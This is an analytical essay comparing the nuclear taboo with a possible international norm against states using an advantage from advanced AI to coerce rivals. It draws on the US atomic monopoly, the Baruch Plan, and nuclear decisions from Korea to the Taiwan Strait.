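# The nuclear taboo as a model for a norm against coercion with advanced AI

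## What the nuclear taboo is, and what an AI counterpart would forbid

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in a war since. Only one country had the bomb then, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) count nine today in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Washington and Moscow also built short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield and, as MacDonald (2022) recalls in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, made extensive plans to use them if a conventional war went badly.

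American leaders of the 1950s expected the use of nuclear weapons to become normal. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who predicted in 1956 that nuclear use "would become accepted throughout the world" as soon as people could get the weapons. More countries did get them, but their use never became accepted. Scholars have offered three main explanations for this non-use: deterrence, a taboo and a tradition.

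### Deterrence, taboo, tradition

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. On this account, the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from using nuclear weapons because each expected the other to retaliate. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist who has done the most to argue that deterrence is only part of the explanation, accepts it as a compelling account of how the superpowers dealt with each other from the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union was becoming able to strike American cities.

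The taboo explanation relies on the idea of a norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. One example is the rule that armies treat medical personnel as neutrals, and not as spoils of war. A norm differs from a mere regularity, because states may refrain from an act for decades only because it never benefits them, without anyone thinking it wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the two by looking for attempts to justify violations. When the United States insisted on keeping land mines in South Korea, it explained at length why it had to, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines.

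A taboo is an unusually forceful norm about something dangerous. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) describes a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, strong enough that use seems unthinkable rather than merely disadvantageous. Tannenwald locates the taboo in people's beliefs about non-use, not in the non-use itself. She also calls it a "bright line" norm, meaning that everyone can tell when a state has crossed it. She concedes that the word "taboo" fits imperfectly. The Hindu taboo on eating beef does not come with permission to stockpile it, whereas the nuclear powers may own their weapons and openly prepare to fire them. The law is also unsettled. In 1996 the World Court advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "generally" unlawful, but could not decide whether that holds for a state whose survival is at stake.

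The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. He points out in *Taboo or tradition?* (2010) that taboos forbid even talk of breaking them, whereas nuclear states have written military strategies that call for using nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. He prefers the term "tradition of non-use", the subject of his book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous, he argues, that any user would damage its own reputation. Leaders foresee this and deter themselves, and with enough repetition the restraint becomes a habit that later leaders feel some obligation to keep. Such a tradition can give way under enough material and political pressure.

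Compellence, which does not explain non-use, means using threats to make another state change what it is doing or give something up. A standing promise to answer a nuclear attack in kind is deterrence, because it is meant only to keep the other state from attacking. President Kennedy used compellence in October 1962, when he ordered a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island.

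### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms with three stages. In the first, advocates, whom the literature calls norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that something everyone regards as natural is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by the battlefield of Solferino in 1859, campaigned in this way on behalf of the wounded in war. Advocates usually need an organisation to work from, and Dunant helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

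If enough governments adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and then spreads rapidly. In the studies that Finnemore and Sikkink review, this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. After that point, states adopt it without much pressure at home, because other states praise those that conform and shame those that do not, and because following the norm has become part of being a respectable state. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the eighty-odd years between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

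In the last stage, governments, armies and professions take the rule for granted and follow it more or less automatically. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Many norms never get this far. Temperance never reached a tipping point, even though many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned for it.

Counting the states that support a norm can be misleading, though, because some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision in 1997 to back a ban mattered more than support from a country that had never made or laid one. The United States refused to join that ban, and the norm spread regardless. A rule about the conduct of whichever state leads in AI would be much more vulnerable to a refusal, since the state that stayed out could be the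 only one the rule was meant to govern.

On Tannenwald's account, the nuclear taboo is encouraging for anyone who hopes to constrain a leading power, because it developed despite long and vocal resistance from the US government. A grassroots anti-nuclear movement, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pressed for it, and the later stalemate between the superpowers helped. Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, would doubt that the movement added much to the restraint states would have shown out of prudence anyway.

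### Why the question arises for AI

Several American companies say they intend to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect that the first state to control such systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The usual argument is that AI systems help to build better AI systems, so a small lead grows into a large one, which the leader uses to develop weapons its rivals cannot match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays are quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought a lead of mere months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

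Researchers disagree about whether such an advantage is possible. Patell and Guest themselves call the capabilities speculative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, argues instead that AI could make military hardware so cheap by the mid-2030s that a disarming strike becomes a realistic option for the state in the lead.

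Rivals may act on the fear before anyone settles the question. Patell and Guest suggest that a government that expected an American advantage to end its country's independence might accept even a risk of nuclear escalation to prevent it. This would be preventive war, which is war begun now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. They add that analysts differ enormously over how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear is harder to calm because AI capability is hard or impossible to count the way missiles and aircraft are, so two governments may read the same balance of power in opposite ways. The practical case for a norm is that one motive for striking early would weaken if rivals had good reason to believe that the leader would not use its lead to coerce them.

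It is also why the dispute over the nuclear record matters. Almost by definition, rivals can no longer deter a state with a decisive strategic advantage. So if fear of retaliation explains all of non-use since 1945, the record offers almost no guidance about how such a state would behave. If Paul's tradition explains non-use, the record offers some guidance, because reputation can restrain a state that nobody can punish by force, at least while it still needs others' good opinion. The record would offer the most guidance if there is a true taboo, since a taboo is supposed to hold even when use would be safe and advantageous.

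### What counts as AI coercion

AI coercion means using, or threatening to use, an advantage gained from advanced AI to force a rival state to yield on something vital. Suppose state A is well ahead of its rival, state B, in AI, and might do any of three things.

- A tells B that it will disable B's power grid unless B gives up a disputed province. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe the sort of tool this would take, an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure.
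- A tells B that it can now find B's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and that it will neutralise them unless B leaves a military alliance.
- A's AI systems have designed weapons that B can neither copy nor stop, and A issues an ultimatum: accept a government of A's choosing within the week.

All three are compellence, but they leave B with different means of resisting. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue rivals while their nuclear deterrents survive, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the rivals lose their deterrents too. The threat to the grid is a case of subnuclear dominance, so ordinary deterrence may still protect B if it has nuclear weapons and A believes it would use them. In the submarine case, A is threatening to take away that protection. The ultimatum could fit either category, depending on what the new weapons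 do.

Most of what states do with AI involves no demand backed by a threat to something another state cannot do without. A's companies may use better AI to win export markets from B's companies, which hurts B without threatening anyone. A's army may use AI to schedule repairs or to spot incoming missiles, and A's diplomats may use it to prepare for a negotiation. The two governments might even use AI together to monitor an arms control agreement.

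Some cases fall awkwardly in between. Suppose A builds an impenetrable missile defence, a possibility that worries some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite. A has made no demand and may sincerely consider the shield defensive. But B no longer has a nuclear deterrent, and both governments know that in every later conversation.

### Forbidding use and forbidding threats

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not threatening to use them. In a footnote to her 1999 article, Tannenwald defines "use" as dropping or launching nuclear weapons for any purpose other than testing, and notes that states have relied on them in other ways, including threats. Three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, MacDonald judged that President Putin's nuclear threats did not directly violate the taboo, although they weakened its foundation.

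The norm does not separate the use of nuclear weapons perfectly from the threat to use them. Tannenwald holds that direct nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack have also lost most of their legitimacy, and the World Court's opinion covered threats as well as use. But the nuclear powers still base their security on a threat to retaliate, and the taboo does not require them to withdraw it because it concerns first use.

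A norm against AI coercion would have to forbid threats as well as attacks. If B gives way to A's threat, the lights in B's cities stay on and there is no attack to condemn, so a rule against attacks alone would apply only when the threat had failed. But threats are much harder to detect. Nuclear explosions leave physical evidence. After the first Soviet test, which was secret, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, as the Modern War Institute recounts. A threat can be made by one official to another in a private room, and it may not need words if B already knows what A could do.

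The other half of the mismatch concerns what the norm is about. For years two moral views of nuclear weapons competed, in Tannenwald's telling. The traditional military view held that technology is neutral and that everything depends on how one uses it. The view that prevailed treats the weapons themselves as off limits, whatever their size and whatever the target, and much of the line's brightness comes from there, because observers need only ask whether the weapon was nuclear. Advanced AI does not lend itself to this. The general-purpose system that could help to write a cyberweapon could also help to design a drug, and few governments would agree to regard it with revulsion. A norm against AI coercion would attach to an act, which means building on the view that lost the nuclear argument: the technology is acceptable, and some things that states might do with it are not. (One could instead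 campaign against the object, by asking states never to build superintelligence. That is a different norm, closer to a ban on possession than to the nuclear taboo.)

The existing taboo may even make an AI counterpart harder to establish. Tannenwald describes "permissive effects," in which a norm that singles out one kind of weapon shields others from scrutiny. A government that wrecked a rival's hospitals and water supply by shutting off the electricity could truthfully say that it had not used nuclear weapons.

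The norm would also have to specify which threats it forbids. A norm against every AI-backed threat would require the leading state to give up deterrence, which no nuclear power has accepted for its nuclear weapons. A norm against compellence alone would be less demanding, but states would need some agreement about which side is trying to change the status quo. If A warns B's navy to keep out of a strait that both claim, and B's ships have sailed there for years, A will call the warning deterrence and B will call it an ultimatum.

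## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which makes these years the closest historical parallel to a one-sided lead in AI. The US government neither attacked the Soviet Union nor gave it an ultimatum. This restraint is impressive only if an attack or an ultimatum would have worked, and it is far from clear that either would have.

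### What the United States could have done

Very few people knew how many bombs the United States had. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" Senator Brien McMahon asked in a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The official totals appear in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals.

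| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

On either count, the arsenal was tiny by later standards. It peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

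The bombs in the stockpile were also not ready to drop. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had, when planners thought they would need about four hundred to defeat the Soviet Union. The historian David Rosenberg found that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a bomb of the 1948 type, and that ground crews had to hoist it into the aircraft from a pit. About thirty B-29 bombers could carry one, all in a single group in New Mexico.

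Even a successful attack might not have ended the war. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the effects of atomic bombing on seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the bombing would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even unite people behind their government. Meanwhile the Soviet army would have been moving west. The American plan of 1948 was a fighting retreat, with the hope of holding the Rhine. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, records that the Joint Chiefs still thought Soviet forces could overrun all of Western Europe except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. Some later scholars think Western intelligence exaggerated the Soviet army's strength, but Truman's advisers had to work from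 the estimates they had. Moscow could not retaliate against American cities, but its ability to take Western Europe in return was a deterrent of a kind.

### Atomic diplomacy

Historians have long disputed how far American leaders tried to use the bomb for diplomatic leverage. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman's government bombed a Japan already close to surrender largely to make Moscow more compliant, above all in Eastern Europe. Barton Bernstein, one of his critics, replied that officials welcomed the effect on Moscow as a bonus but would have dropped the bombs without it. Their dispute is about motives in the summer of 1945. It is clearer that the bomb achieved little in diplomacy afterwards.

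Before the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that he wanted the bomb in his pocket to help him through the talks. At a reception, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked back that he would pull one out if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov did not give way, and the ministers went home without an agreement. In Moscow that December, Byrnes accepted mostly cosmetic changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet side, thinks that Stalin had decided to appear unafraid, and that the bomb, if anything, made his diplomats more stubborn.

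Byrnes never explicitly linked a demand to the bomb. He relied on Molotov knowing that it existed. This kind of unspoken pressure would be the hardest to police under a norm against AI coercion.

The second attempt was more visible. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and in July Truman sent about sixty B-29s to bases in Britain. Newspapers took them for atomic bombers, but none could carry an atomic bomb and no atomic bombs went with them. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months and lifted it in May 1949, after it had become clear that the Western airlift could supply the city. He did not shoot at the transport planes, and the B-29s may have helped to deter him, although he had other reasons to avoid a war. There is little sign that they compelled him to do anything.

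### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered, with conditions, to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, from mining onward, and send inspectors into every country. No great power could veto the punishment of states that cheated. The United States would hand over its own bombs only when the controls were working.

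Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then discuss controls. It had understandable objections to Baruch's version, which would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own work and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons and the knowledge of how to make more. Without a veto, it would also have depended on a United Nations in which Washington could usually find a majority. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he showed no wish to abandon it.

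American officials also came to fear a deal on international control. NSC 68 argued that such a deal would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the American bomb offset the Soviet army. It also argued that effective control would require opening up Soviet society so much that the Soviet system would have to change.

The Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on the use of nuclear weapons throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Tannenwald calls this "normative power politics", in which a state tries to discredit a weapon because it favours an adversary. American leaders dismissed the proposals, with some justification, as propaganda from a government that was building its own bomb. But the proposals drew on real public feeling and helped to keep the subject under discussion at the UN. A state that lagged in AI would have the same motive to propose a norm against AI coercion, and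 the leading state would have the same excuse for ignoring it.

### The case for an ultimatum

Some people thought the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is the clearest example of someone who supported coercing a rival without being belligerent. He wanted a world government with a monopoly on major weapons, because he believed that two nuclear-armed blocs would eventually fight a war that neither could survive. He had supported appeasement in the 1930s and regretted it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reconstructs his conditions for a justified war: a state refuses to join the world government and can't be persuaded peacefully, the war is winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government is democratic, and the purpose is to make later wars less likely.

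Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before resorting to it. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance should invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms, and go to war with it if it refused. At about the same time he wrote that if the rest of the world insisted on international control of atomic energy to the point of war, "it is highly probable that the Soviet government would give way". By March 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he offered "no opinion" on whether Moscow would comply. In May he wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

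Scholars disagree about whether Russell's policy toward the USSR amounted to preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat to prevent a war and did not call for one. Perkins calls the same policy a conditional form of preventive war. Russell denied for years that he had advocated preventive war, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959, he said it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

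Russell's proposal was compellence, and its moral appeal depended on the prediction that the Soviet Union would back down. Once he lost faith in that prediction, he was recommending a threat that he expected to end in war. Albert Einstein shared Russell's fear of an arms race and his hope for world government, but avoided this problem. Blitz quotes him as wanting to invite the Russians to join a world government and, if they declined, to go ahead without them while leaving the way open for them to join later.

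In the US military, the argument was more about who would strike first than about world government. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught that no defence could stop most of an attacking bomber force, so the only protection was to destroy the enemy's air power before it took off. He considered such an attack defensive. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country revise its definition of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy inflicted serious damage. The Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to Truman with the paragraphs containing this recommendation in brackets, noting that the decision was political and therefore his to make.

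The most prominent public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

### Why Truman's government refused

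Truman wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by Gentile, that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against taking the memoirs as a guide to the period, because Truman wrote them when deterrence had become the accepted doctrine, whereas planners in the late 1940s were mainly thinking about how to win. NSC 68 is better evidence, since its drafters had to consider preventive war seriously, even though they rejected it. They wrote some months after the first Soviet test and expected Moscow to be able to seriously damage vital American centres within four years, so the motive for striking early was about as strong as it had ever been.

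NSC 68 objected to a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union first on military grounds. It did not expect the attack, though powerful, to make the Kremlin capitulate, and Soviet forces could still occupy most or all of Eurasia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that many people in Western Europe would doubt the war was just. The victors would then struggle to build a decent international order and would be little closer to winning the ideological contest. NSC 68 did allow the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was on its way.

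The drafters dismissed an ultimatum in half a sentence, writing that negotiation was limited partly because the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to extract agreements from Moscow. This is the closest thing in the record to a rule against using a technological lead to coerce a rival, but they stated it as a fact and gave no reason for it.

### Weighing the explanations

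The scarcity of bombs explains much of American restraint, especially before 1948. Nine or thirteen bombs were too few to risk a world war on. But according to American Diplomacy, Truman did not learn the true size of the stockpile until 1947, so it could hardly have determined his choices in the first year and a half. The government also still rejected war in 1950, when it had 299 bombs. Soviet conventional strength fits the whole period better as an explanation, and it is the first argument against war in NSC 68.

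The evidence for moral revulsion at atomic weapons is mixed. Truman halted the atomic bombing of Japan the day after Nagasaki, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission, and he later said that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Most Americans did not share his discomfort. Tannenwald reports that about 86 percent approved of the bombings in surveys taken shortly after the war, and she does not claim that a taboo existed yet. NSC 68 says that Americans would find starting a war by surprise repugnant, but it does not suggest that they would recoil from atomic weapons as such. That repugnance reflects an older norm against aggression, which concerns an act rather than an object. A norm against AI coercion would also have to concern an act.

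Domestic politics is hard to separate from this. Gentile quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who recalled that preventive war was a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. A president who wanted such a war would have had to persuade a public that had just brought its soldiers home, or attack without seeking its consent.

George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) takes the question of why the United States neither fought nor threatened a preventive war more seriously than most books do, and sets out the case for such a war in full. A one-sided war with crude bombs might have prevented a later war with hydrogen bombs on both sides. According to Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's answer is that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Quester also doubted that victory would have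 settled the nuclear problem for good. His main thesis is plausible, but the years 1945–1949 cannot confirm it, because the United States had no easy victory available to reject on moral grounds.

A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would face that choice. It would have enough weapons, and its rival would have no army that could seize a continent in reply. If the advantage were permanent, Quester's worry about a temporary solution would not apply either. Of the objections in NSC 68, only the moral and political ones would remain: the revulsion of the leader's own citizens, the opinion of its allies, and the difficulty of governing what it had won. Some of these would not apply to an ultimatum if the rival gave in at once, because there would be none of the bloodshed that made preventive war repugnant. The moral and political objections might still be enough to restrain the leader,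 but they were never tested alone in the 1940s, because military caution always favored restraint too.

American restraint also did little to reassure Moscow. The Soviet programme ran at full speed throughout the monopoly and produced a successful test in August 1949. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* notes that American experts had not expected one before 1952, and War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* adds that US intelligence gave no warning. Stalin had little evidence of restraint. He knew about the ruins of Hiroshima, Byrnes's jokes, the bombers in Britain, and a disarmament plan under which the Americans disarmed last. American officials had written that they were not prepared to coerce him, but they did so in a top-secret document that the government declassified in 1975.

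## Nuclear weapons considered and rejected, from Korea to Vietnam

When the American atomic monopoly ended in August 1949, the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. Over the next two decades, American officials considered using them in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait, against enemies who had no bomb until China tested one in October 1964. Such cases led Tannenwald to doubt that deterrence fully explained American restraint, since it could not explain restraint toward an enemy without nuclear weapons. Her doubt is reasonable, but all of these enemies had Soviet backing, so there was always some risk of Soviet retaliation.

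### Korea, 1950–1953

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in the autumn of 1950 and drove the American-led United Nations forces back down the peninsula. On 30 November Truman told reporters that his government had always actively considered using the bomb. Within days Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to argue against using it. In December General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, sent Washington a list of targets that would require 26 atomic bombs. Truman never authorised an attack, although in the spring of 1951 he sent bombers and nine atomic bombs to the western Pacific in case the war spread.

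The objections to using nuclear weapons in Korea were mostly practical. The Joint Chiefs wanted to save the stockpile for a possible war in Europe and saw few targets in Korea worth a bomb. The Soviet Union had only a small arsenal and could hardly have reached American cities, but it might have struck Japan or the Korean ports that supplied the UN forces. Tannenwald reports that Truman himself recoiled at the thought of using atomic weapons again.

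Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was more willing to consider nuclear weapons. On 11 February he suggested to his National Security Council that the area around Kaesong would be a good target for tactical atomic weapons. American commanders complained that the enemy was massing troops there, in a zone exempt from attack because of the armistice talks. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise even to raise the idea with the allies yet. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from other weapons. According to the minutes published by the U.S. State Department, he wanted to break down this "false distinction".

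The subject came up again at the end of March, when a participant named Malott urged the council to use a couple of atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the allies would take it very badly because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. State Department's minutes, he and Dulles agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to go. The allies were worried partly because they feared Soviet retaliation against them, so what Washington called world opinion already reflected some deterrence.

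Notes published by the U.S. State Department also record a military objection. At a meeting between diplomats and the Joint Chiefs that spring, one speaker pointed out that the communist troops were well dug in along 150 miles of front and made a much poorer atomic target than the Americans. Eisenhower was not convinced. In May, he thought atomic weapons might be a cheaper way to deal with the enemy's dugouts than conventional ones, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Later that month, the council endorsed a contingency plan that included atomic attacks on China if the war had to expand.

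The two sides signed an armistice in July, before anyone had to carry out the plan. Eisenhower later wrote that he had warned the communist side that, without progress, the United States would act "without inhibition in our use of weapons". Dulles claimed in *Life* magazine in 1956 that such warnings had ended the war. Historians have argued about this ever since, as Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War* (1988) notes. Stalin's death in March 1953 is at least as good an explanation, and how clearly the warnings reached Beijing is uncertain.

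Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* treats the war as the precedent for the later tradition of non-use. The war also set a precedent for nuclear threats, because Eisenhower did not use the bomb but believed that threatening to use it had worked.

### The campaign to make the bomb ordinary

Eisenhower's government wanted to spend less on conventional forces and rely more on nuclear weapons, which it considered cheaper. The policy made sense only if other governments believed the United States would use these weapons. The belief that nuclear weapons were uniquely wrong was therefore a practical problem for Washington. Tannenwald finds that by the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" attached to them.

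Tannenwald recounts that on 7 October 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that it had to find some way to "remove the taboo" from using nuclear weapons. At the end of the month Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a statement of basic security policy under which the United States would regard nuclear weapons in a war "as available for use as other munitions". Dulles was already speaking of a taboo only eight years after Nagasaki, when there had been just one war in which the United States could have used the bomb again and did not.

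The armed services carried out their half of the policy by working nuclear weapons into their plans and units and shipping large numbers of small ones to Europe. In December 1954 NATO authorised its commanders to plan on using nuclear weapons promptly against a Soviet attack, even a purely conventional one.

The other half was persuasion, and Dulles did most of it. At a press conference that same month, he said that atomic weapons would gradually become conventional weapons for tactical purposes. He argued that they merely had "greater destructive capacities" than earlier weapons, and pointed out that the Allies had already devastated German cities without them. In March 1955 a reporter asked Eisenhower about using tactical atomic weapons in a war in East Asia. He answered that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything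 else". The next day Vice President Nixon said in Chicago that tactical atomic explosives "are now conventional".

All this was surely meant in part to make American threats more believable to Moscow and Beijing. But Tannenwald shows that officials also made the same arguments in secret meetings, where they described the problem as revulsion at home and among allied publics. In 1957 Dulles told the council that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought using such weapons was wrong "as a result of deep religious feelings", and Dulles took this objection at face value.

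Dulles had assured Eisenhower that the main allies understood the American position, although he admitted in discussions published by the U.S. State Department that there had been no formal talks with them. He raised it with Britain and France at Bermuda in December 1953 and, according to the department's record of his report, met what he called "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the communists restarted the war in Korea.

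By 1957 Dulles was sometimes making the allies' argument himself. The military wanted to send two nuclear-capable weapons, a large cannon and the Honest John rocket, to South Korea. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 318th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Dulles warned of serious repercussions in Japan and doubted that having the two weapons there was worth appearing to violate the armistice. The United States sent them anyway in early 1958. Allied opinion was evidently a weaker obstacle to deploying nuclear weapons than to firing them.

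### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

In the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led army fighting French rule in Indochina, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. France asked for American air strikes. Admiral Radford, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured intervening, and a Pentagon study group estimated that three tactical atomic weapons would be enough to break the siege. Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, later said Dulles had offered him two atomic bombs, but Dulles denied it.

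General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, opposed US intervention at Dien Bien Phu because he expected air strikes to fail and ground troops to follow. Eisenhower would not act without the support of Congress and the allies, and Britain refused to join. The Viet Minh could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China might have sent troops, as it had in Korea. The French garrison fell on 7 May 1954.

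According to his biographer Stephen Ambrose, Eisenhower told an aide that the United States could not use "those awful things against Asians for the second time in less than ten years". If he said it, it is the clearest moral objection attributed to him in these crises. But archivists at Eisenhower's presidential library have since questioned how many interviews Ambrose had with him. The quotation is also hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's suggestion in 1953 that Kaesong was a good target for tactical nuclear weapons, and his remark in 1955 that such weapons could be used like bullets.

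In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy, an island just off its coast held by the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. Radford and most of the Joint Chiefs wanted to defend such islands, if necessary by attacking the mainland, and expected to need nuclear weapons against a major assault. Ridgway again dissented. Eisenhower kept his options open. His remark comparing nuclear weapons to bullets and Nixon's speech were both warnings to Beijing. China offered talks in April 1955. The Soviet Union was China's ally but showed little wish to fight over Quemoy, so the risk of nuclear retaliation was real but modest.

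These threats were meant to deter an invasion, and the emerging taboo did not prevent Eisenhower from making them. But they may have contributed to China's decision to build its own bomb, which Mao Zedong made in January 1955. Historians commonly count American nuclear threats among his reasons.

The shelling resumed more heavily in August 1958. General Nathan Twining, who had succeeded Radford, expected to begin with small nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields and, if those failed, to attack targets as far north as Shanghai. He accepted that this would probably bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan. Eisenhower told his commanders to plan on fighting with conventional weapons first and reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. American warships escorted supply convoys toward Quemoy, and the blockade failed. In September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Eisenhower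 that a nuclear attack on China would draw a nuclear response. Deterrence explains this crisis better than any other from 1950 to 1968.

### Fallout and the test ban

Unfortunately for Dulles, his campaign coincided with the testing of the hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested one, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

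Japan had seen some anti-nuclear protest before the Bravo test. In October 1949, residents of Hiroshima broke the American occupation's rules to hold the first rally openly demanding abolition of the bomb. After Bravo, the protest became a mass movement. Women in Tokyo's Suginami district helped start a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 about a third of the country's population had signed it.

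The movement spread to North America and Western Europe. Nuclear tests produce strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that can cause cancer, and scientists had found it in animal bones and milk products. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, appealed by radio for an end to testing. In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, an American group, took out an advertisement in the *New York Times* that called for people to put loyalty to "the human community" above loyalty to their nation. Other protesters sailed into the testing zones. Governments kept peace groups under surveillance. Tannenwald writes that they also suppressed information about radiation and spread pro-nuclear propaganda, some of which they knew was false.

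She thinks the campaigners' main achievement was to make people see the bomb as more like a poison than a very large explosive. American officials had feared this comparison from the start, because most countries regarded poison gas as illegitimate. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan in 1945, the War Department worked hard to play them down. Fallout made the danger of radiation impossible to play down. It left traces in children's milk during peacetime, which made it hard to see the bomb as just another weapon.

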